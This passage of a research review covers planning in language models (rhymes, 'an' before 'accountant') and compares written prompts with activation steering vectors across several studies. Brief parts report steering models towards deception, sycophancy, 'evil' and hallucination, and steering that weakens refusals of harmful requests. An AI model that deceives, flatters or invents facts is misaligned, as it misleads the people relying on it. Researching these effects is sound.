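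The features for the sound did control the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed them at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. That is fairly good for models that rhyme only moderately well; without intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time.

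Preparation for the new rhyme was much harder to find. Steering changed the middle of the line, but the new wording didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. Steered models supplied that rhyme equally often after the new wording and after the original.

This seems to conflict with the result from Maar and colleagues, whose 23 models included Qwen3, but the two tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new sound while the model chose its last word, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so that only the wording could suggest a rhyme, and checked whether the result was better than chance. Their test could therefore detect a weak tendency to prepare for the rhyme that Hanna and Ameisen's would miss. Hanna and Ameisen's results for the two larger models also moved slightly in the direction that planning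 would predict.

A few features for specific words, including "night", were active shortly before the word appeared. Strengthening such a feature while the model continued a children's story could produce a whole phrase, such as "She saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10 per cent of attempts gave a coherent text that contained the word and led up to it.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

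Planning is easier to find when the model has to look only one word past the next. An English speaker has to know whether "accountant" or "doctor" is coming before choosing between "an" and "a". Hanna and Ameisen built three tasks on this kind of agreement:

| Choice | Start of the sentence | Expected ending | Results in Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | Reliable only from 14 billion parameters |
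| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | Perfect from 8 billion parameters |
| el / la (Spanish) | A description of a sea animal with eight tentacles | el pulpo (octopus) | Weak on "la" at every size |

The smaller models often produced the correct answer but failed to prepare for it, choosing the wrong word beforehand in phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

At the word "is" in the accountant sentence, the models had active features for "accountant". Switching off these features made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the model would otherwise have used the wrong article. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. There was almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because "a" is so common that a model can predict it without using the noun.

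When the researchers boosted the same features while freezing all the others, most of the benefit disappeared. The effect must therefore pass mainly through intermediate features, including some that promote "a" or "an", rather than the direction for "accountant" raising the score of "an" directly. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like one long word, but that is much less plausible for "is 1", where planning also appeared.

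Maar and colleagues found similar effects in all 23 of their models. They built steering vectors from questions with different answers, such as "elephant" and "whale", and applied them before the answer began. The steering changed the noun in some cases and shifted the choice between "a" and "an" toward the article that fit the target noun. The noun changed less often when the question strongly suggested the original answer.

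They also gave Gemma 3 27B a question about seven keys, four of which were lost, and started its answer with "Now there". The correct continuation is "are 3". Steering towards an answer of 1 made the model write "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. The vector must have carried something about the number itself, and not only the verb, because the model never answered "1" when the researchers simply wrote "is" into the prompt. Steering worked much less often on the other prompts.

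Models don't plan this way consistently. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found that Gemma 2 2B planned on some short Python programming problems and improvised on others, with no clear rule for which. Some of its plans led to wrong answers. On a poem task where the model Haiku had planned, Gemma improvised and still produced a valid poem. The version of Gemma without instruction tuning also planned, so the ability comes from ordinary training on text, although tuning may help a model choose between competing plans.

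### Useful now or useful later

Wu and colleagues describe a breadcrumbs account, in which activations predict later words only because information that helps with the current token happens to stay useful. In a story set in a hospital, for example, activations that encode the setting help predict the next word and also make "doctor" more likely ten words later. A probe could predict "doctor" from those activations even though the model had prepared nothing for that word.

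For ordinary text, later evidence mostly supports this account. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) fitted linear maps that predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the activations of Gemma 2. It then compared how much the maps relied on each feature with a score for how much the feature was pre-cached, meaning computed for the sake of later tokens. The correlation was negative at every distance, so the features most useful for predicting later tokens tended to be those that also help predict the current one. Ma and Rui's results also support the account. On general text, their probes' predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than guesses based on word frequency.

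An average over ordinary text could miss planning that happens only when a task calls for it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on different artificial tasks. The computation before the first output token was informative mainly about the next few tokens when the task was to produce strings that follow a grammar, but it stayed informative about much later tokens when the task was to find a path. This evidence is also correlational, but it suggests that how far ahead a model prepares depends on the task.

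The couplet about the carrot is hard to explain as breadcrumbs. The lines ending in "rabbit" and "habit" both begin with "His hunger was", so the choice between these candidates did not visibly change the token right after the newline. The lines first differ three words later. We would expect this if the network had computed the candidates for later use, although one pair of lines is slight evidence and the probabilities of the next token may still have shifted.

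A representation can be both a breadcrumb and part of a plan. Wu and colleagues ask whether information is useful for the current token, while the conditions for planning concern whether it changes a later word and the path to it. When a model chooses "an", the representation of "accountant" is useful immediately and also determines the following word. It can therefore count as planning without being pre-caching in Wu and colleagues' sense.

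Hanna and Ameisen think pre-training does little to encourage models to plan backwards. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" doesn't have to continue from its mistake, because the training text supplies the correct "an" at the next step. A model that learns from text it has written itself, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, does have to continue from its mistakes. They expect such training to encourage planning more, but none of these experiments compared models trained in the two ways.

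## Prompts compared with vectors added to the activations

Maar and colleagues steered couplets to test for planning, so they had no reason to check whether a written request for a different rhyme would have worked better. Anyone who wants to control a model's output needs to know which method works better. Researchers have therefore tried both on the same targets, such as a more sycophantic answer or one that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and had a judge (usually another language model) rate the text. The neurofeedback experiment, which compared fixed with freely written text, instead measured the activation itself.

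A good prompt usually does better than a vector added at one layer. The gap is small for broad traits such as personality and very large for exact wording. Vectors trained to copy a prompt's effect can match or slightly outperform it.

### Making a steering vector

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Like the vectors for rhymes, it is the difference between two average activations. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) builds one for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B by subtracting the average activation over non-altruistic answers from the average over altruistic ones. It uses only pairs of answers in which a judge agreed that the altruistic answer showed the trait and the other did not.

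Chen and colleagues developed the method in 2025. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes its data. Each trait has five instructions that bring it out, five that bring out the opposite, and 20 questions. The model answers every question ten times under each instruction, which gives 1,000 answers on each side before a judge discards the failures.

There are many ways to compute such a vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors from prompts alone, from prompts with answers and from answers alone, using either the last token or an average over all tokens. Other methods train the vector directly instead of averaging activations, adjusting it to make example answers that show the trait more probable.

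The researcher then adds the vector to the residual stream, most often at one layer and on every token of the answer. *Persona Vectors in Games* uses layer 20 of 28, and *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) uses layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) instead adds the vector at every layer, but only on the last token of the prompt.

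### Why a strong push ruins the text

The hardest choice is the strength α. Consider the simplest case, in which a researcher adds the vector just before the network computes its next-token scores. Leaving out the usual rescaling, the score of token *k* becomes

$$z_k' = w_k \cdot (h + \alpha v) = z_k + \alpha\,(w_k \cdot v)$$

Every token's score changes in proportion to α, whatever the context. Suppose that at some point in a sentence about a ship, "harbour" has a score of 12 and "treasure" has a score of 6. A pirate vector adds 2 to "treasure" for each unit of α and nothing to "harbour". At α = 2, "treasure" reaches 10 and is about 14 per cent as likely as "harbour", so the model will sometimes produce it. At α = 10, "treasure" reaches 26, which is probably more than any other word scores at almost any position, and the model repeats "treasure" over and over.

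In the middle of the network the damage is less direct. If an activation has a length of 10 and the researcher adds a vector of length 30 at right angles, the new length is about 31.6. When the next layer rescales its input, it shrinks the original activation to roughly a third of its former strength, including whatever the network needs for grammar and for the user's question. Later layers also receive activations unlike any they handled in training.

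Bas and Novak found that as they raised the steering strength from 1 to 20 in Llama 3.1 8B, the target trait became stronger, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence fell the whole way. Sometimes the damage includes longer answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above.

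Researchers therefore try a range of strengths and keep the one that works best. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) expresses strength as a fraction of the typical activation size, tries values from 0.05 to 0.75, and uses the highest one at which at most 10 per cent of the output is incoherent. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that text turned to gibberish above 0.4. These figures can't be compared with Bas and Novak's range of 1 to 20, because the effect of a given α depends on the length of the vector and on how many layers and tokens it is added to.

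### Prompting comes first in AxBench

The best-known comparison is a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. It covers 500 concepts in each setting, using instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and two layers in each. For every concept, the model answers ten ordinary instructions while one of the methods tries to bring the concept into the answer. A judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things:

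- how well the answer includes the concept
- how well it relates to the instruction
- how fluent it is.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of these points:

$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

An answer with 2 points for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency gets 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method gains nothing by producing nonsense that mentions the concept.

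| Method | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to the activations in a few directions) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with a small number of added parameters) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.239 |
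| Feature from a sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 0.098 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. Ordinary steering vectors did even worse than their average scores suggest. The judge gives only whole points, so an answer that scores above zero on all three counts has an overall score of at least 1. An average of 0.239 therefore means that at most 24 per cent of the answers steered with a difference of averages scored above zero on all three counts.

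The selection procedure favored the vectors over the prompts. Wu, Arora and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each vector and concept, chose the one that did best on five of the instructions, and scored it on the other five. They tried each prompt only once. Prompting's score also rose from about 0.7 in the smaller model to about 1.07 in the larger one, while ReFT-r1's score did not rise.

The concepts, on the other hand, may have favoured prompts. They came from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features, many of which concern particular words rather than broad ideas. The choice of features also affects the score. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's score. This was a large improvement for autoencoders, but LoRA had scored well below prompting.

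Later methods scored higher than prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors at every layer to reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations. These vectors scored 0.871 in the smaller model and 1.120 in the larger one, while prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075 at the same settings. The gain came from answers that expressed the concept more clearly, but the smaller model's answers also became noticeably less relevant.

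AxBench would not detect other kinds of damage, such as lost knowledge or weaker refusals of harmful requests. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two models, including the one from Heyman and Vandeputte, and added measures of mathematics, knowledge, social bias and safety. Some activation methods expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but all of these caused more side effects overall. That conclusion depends on how Yang and colleagues combine the side effects into one number, but it fits *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one often changed many others.

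### Broad traits and exact wording in Llama and Qwen

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested how much the result depends on what the researcher asks for. Their targets have three levels of detail. For one personality trait, the broad target is to express autonomy, the intermediate one is to express it through self-directed choice, and the exact one is to use the word "self-authored". The score is again a harmonic mean for concept, instruction and fluency, but on a scale of 0 to 4. Averaging their scores over personality, sentiment and language style gives these results:

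| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: broad | Intermediate | Exact | Qwen 2.5 7B: broad | Intermediate | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.33 | 3.50 | 3.21 | 3.08 | 3.36 | 3.27 |
| Difference between two averages | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| RePS (a trained vector) | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |

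For broad targets, the trained vectors do about as well as an instruction, though not as well as a prompt with examples. They barely work for exact wording. The formula for the scores suggests that this is because the vectors push equally at every token. Producing "self-authored" once, in a suitable place, requires a push that is strong there and weak everywhere else. An even push suits a broad trait much better, because the trait can show in almost any word.

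Xu and colleagues think this explains part of prompting's lead in AxBench, whose concepts are often narrow. In their own tests, even the simple difference of averages, which did very badly in AxBench, works nearly as well as an instruction when the target is broad.

Bas and Novak found a similar divide in Llama 3.1 8B across 50 behaviours, scored from 0 to 100. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for undesirable behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It was much worse at imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1) and recognisable types such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the network already has but can't supply knowledge about a person.

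Steering's small wins deserve some scepticism, because these scores measure only the trait, and a trait score of 90.8 is of little use if the answer is hard to follow. Over all behaviours, average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and the steered answers often drifted away from the question. If the steering average includes the very high strengths in the experiment, it overstates how much coherence is lost at a sensible strength.

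Heyman and Vandeputte made a fairer comparison. They adjusted the strength of each vector until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, and only then compared the traits. They averaged the scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Persona vector at one layer | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vectors at every layer | 91.3 | 83.6 |
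| Trained vectors at every layer, with a separate strength for each token | 96.4 | 83.9 |

A persona vector does produce its trait. When Heyman and Vandeputte let coherence drop to 80 out of 100, the scores in the second row rose to 49.8 and 74.8. But at equal quality, it is a weak substitute for an instruction. The trained vectors do far better, perhaps partly because their training uses only prompted answers that a judge approved, which excludes the prompt's failures.

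An injected vector also had a stronger effect than a written text in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026). The "twins" are simulated people, and the text was meant to put them in a certain emotional state. It moved their answers on a check of that state by 0.63 points from the control condition. The weakest vector moved them by 1.40 points in the same direction, and the strongest by 2.24. Some of this difference may come from the different prompt and output structure used in the vector runs. The reported correlation with the control condition dropped from 0.59 at the weakest strength to 0.02 at the strongest, which suggests that a strong vector wiped out the differences between the simulated people.

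Prompts and vectors can also work together. Heyman and Vandeputte combined them for formatting instructions, such as to answer in capital letters, in four models from the Phi, Gemma and Mistral families. Adding a vector alongside the prompt raised the share of instructions followed from 72.5 to 89.8 per cent in Phi-3-mini and from 85.7 to 93.1 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. Coherence fell by between 0.2 points (Gemma 2 9B) and 6 points (Mistral 7B).

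### A prompt as a set of changes to the activations

The trained vectors work because Heyman and Vandeputte treat a prompt as a kind of steering. They take an answer that the model wrote under a prompt for, say, sycophancy, and run the same words through the network with and without that prompt. The difference at each token is the prompt's effect on the activation there:

$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with prompt}} - h_i^{\text{without prompt}}$$

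The words are identical in both runs, as in the experiments on implicit control. In Llama 3.2 3B, the prompt moved the activations a long way on some tokens and hardly at all on others. A vector of constant strength can't do this. To measure the mismatch, they divide the size of the error by the size of the prompt's own effect:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_i^{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_i^{\text{vector}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i^{\text{prompt}} \rVert}$$

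Without steering, this error is 1. Suppose a prompt moves one token by (4, 0) and the next by (0.5, 0), while a steering vector moves both by (2, 0). The errors are 2 / 4 = 0.5 and 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, and their average is 1.75. By this measure, the vector imitates the prompt worse than no steering does, although it points in the right direction.

In Llama 3.2 3B, Heyman and Vandeputte found that the relative error rose above 1 at the layer where they added an ordinary vector, then fell below 1 in later layers. The rest of the network therefore seems to correct part of the mismatch.

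Their best method gives every layer one direction $z$ and lets the activation determine how far to move along it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,z$$

From layer 10 onwards, this came closer to the original prompt's effect than other instructions for the same trait did. For sycophancy, then, much of a prompt's effect inside this network consists of moving the activations along one direction per layer, by different amounts on different tokens. This is good evidence that prompts and vectors can act on the same directions. The result doesn't hold for every prompt, since training barely reduced the error for several instructions about format.

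Persona vectors offer a simpler way to look for the overlap. Before the model has written a word of its answer, a researcher can project the activation on the prompt's last token onto the vector. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses this projection to forecast how a chatbot with a given system prompt (the standing instructions set by its developer) will behave:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

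Here *a* is the activation on the last token of the system prompt and *v* is the persona vector. To check how well the score forecasts the trait, the study fits a line between the score and the level of the trait that the prompt specified. The fit shows whether stronger instructions move the activation further along the vector, but it is weaker evidence about the answer, since the model could still fail to follow the instruction. The scores also have very different ranges for different traits, so equal scores for sycophancy and humour don't predict equal amounts of each.

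Some overlap is inevitable because the vectors come from answers to prompts that ask for the trait. A projection would be more informative for a prompt that changes the trait without naming it.

### Adding examples and a vector together

If prompts and vectors act on the same thing, one should be able to substitute for the other. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, using personas that Llama 3.1 8B doesn't normally adopt, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. They asked the model whether a given statement was something it would say, and measured the probability of the answer that fits the persona. They put up to 128 earlier questions in the prompt, with answers that fit the persona, while also adding a steering vector at various strengths.

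Their model of the results works in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the persona's answer divided by the probability of the other one:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

*N* is the number of examples and *m* is the strength of the vector. The constant *b* is the starting point, with no examples and no vector. α makes each further example count for less than the one before, and is not a steering strength here. The four constants *a*, *b*, γ and α come from fitting the equation to the data.

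With invented values of *a* = 1, *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and no vector, the two answers become equally likely when √*N* = 4, which takes 16 examples. With *m* = 1 it takes nine, and with *m* = −1 it takes 25. The same vector can seem weak or strong depending on the prompt. Setting *m* = 1 raises the probability from 1.8 to 4.7 per cent with no examples, but from 50 to 73 per cent with 16.

Any comparison of prompts and added vectors should account for how the two interact. A vector that hardly changes the output on its own may have a large effect when the prompt has already brought the model close to switching from one behaviour to another. Near that point, a small change to the prompt or the vector can change the behaviour abruptly.

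The equation fits well. Bigelow and colleagues fitted its constants to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at the others. The predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, though a high correlation is fairly easy to get when probabilities run from almost 0 to almost 1 along a smooth curve. In a more demanding test, the equation predicted the number of examples needed to reach the switching point, with a correlation of 0.97. Besides Llama, they tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

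Bigelow and colleagues interpret the result in terms of belief. In their account, examples are evidence for a persona, while a vector changes how probable the persona is before any examples are seen. But the equation only adds the two contributions together, so it is equally consistent with treating the vector as a fixed amount of extra evidence.

The rule describes only averages over many questions with two possible answers each, and it breaks down when the vector is too strong. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. Vectors built from prompts with many examples were weaker than vectors built from a single question, even after the researchers scaled them to the same length. The researchers have no explanation for this difference.

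### How much of a prompt fits into one vector

Examples in a prompt can also teach a task. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model will usually continue with "slow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) argued in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that the network often compresses such examples into a single vector and then applies it to the new word. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced a similar vector to a few attention heads in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. When they added it in the middle layers, the model performed the task in prompts with no examples, including ordinary prose. To some extent, they could also add two vectors together to make the model perform a more complex task.

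Different prompts for the same task can produce different vectors. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) later compared vectors from examples with vectors from written instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds came from attention heads that only partly overlapped, and using both together helped more than using either alone. An instruction and a set of examples can therefore lead to the same answer through partly different computations, and a vector taken from one misses some of what the other does.

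The format instructions give a rough idea of how much one vector can carry. Gemma 2 9B produced the requested format 11.4 per cent of the time by chance and 85.7 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for it, a difference of 74.3 points. Heyman and Vandeputte tried several vectors at a single layer without the written request:

| Vector at one layer | Format correct | Share of the prompt's effect |
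|---|---|---|
| Trained, constant strength | 13.4% | 3% |
| Difference of averages, strength adjusted to a set level | 30.8% | 26% |
| Trained, separate strength for each token | 66.1% | 74% |

The share in the last column is the gain over no instruction divided by 74.3. It varies a good deal between models, and in Mistral 7B the vector in the last row did slightly better than the prompt. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable because five types of instruction contain a detail such as the number of sections. A single vector for "use sections" can't specify how many.

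In these results, adding a vector often falls short of prompting more because of when the vector is added than because of its direction. All three methods add one direction at one layer, and the one that learns when to add it recovers most of the prompt's effect.

### Directions that work when a researcher sets them

As with injected concepts, adding a vector shows that a direction affects the output, but not that the model would move its own activations along it. Bas and Novak's hallucination vector raised the trait by more than 60 points over prompting, which shows how easily someone with access to the activations can make Llama 3.1 8B invent things.

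Heyman and Vandeputte come closer to showing that a prompt depends on a direction in the activations, because they measure the shift that the prompt produces and build vectors to match it. But a vector that reproduces a prompt's effect could be a second way of getting the same result. To show that the prompt depends on the direction, an experiment would again have to cancel the shift while keeping the prompt in place.

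Failures are just as hard to interpret. When adding a vector has no effect, the network may not use that direction, or the researcher may have estimated it poorly, picked the wrong layer or added it at the wrong tokens. Autoencoder features, for example, looked almost useless for steering until Jørgensen and Hansen chose them differently.
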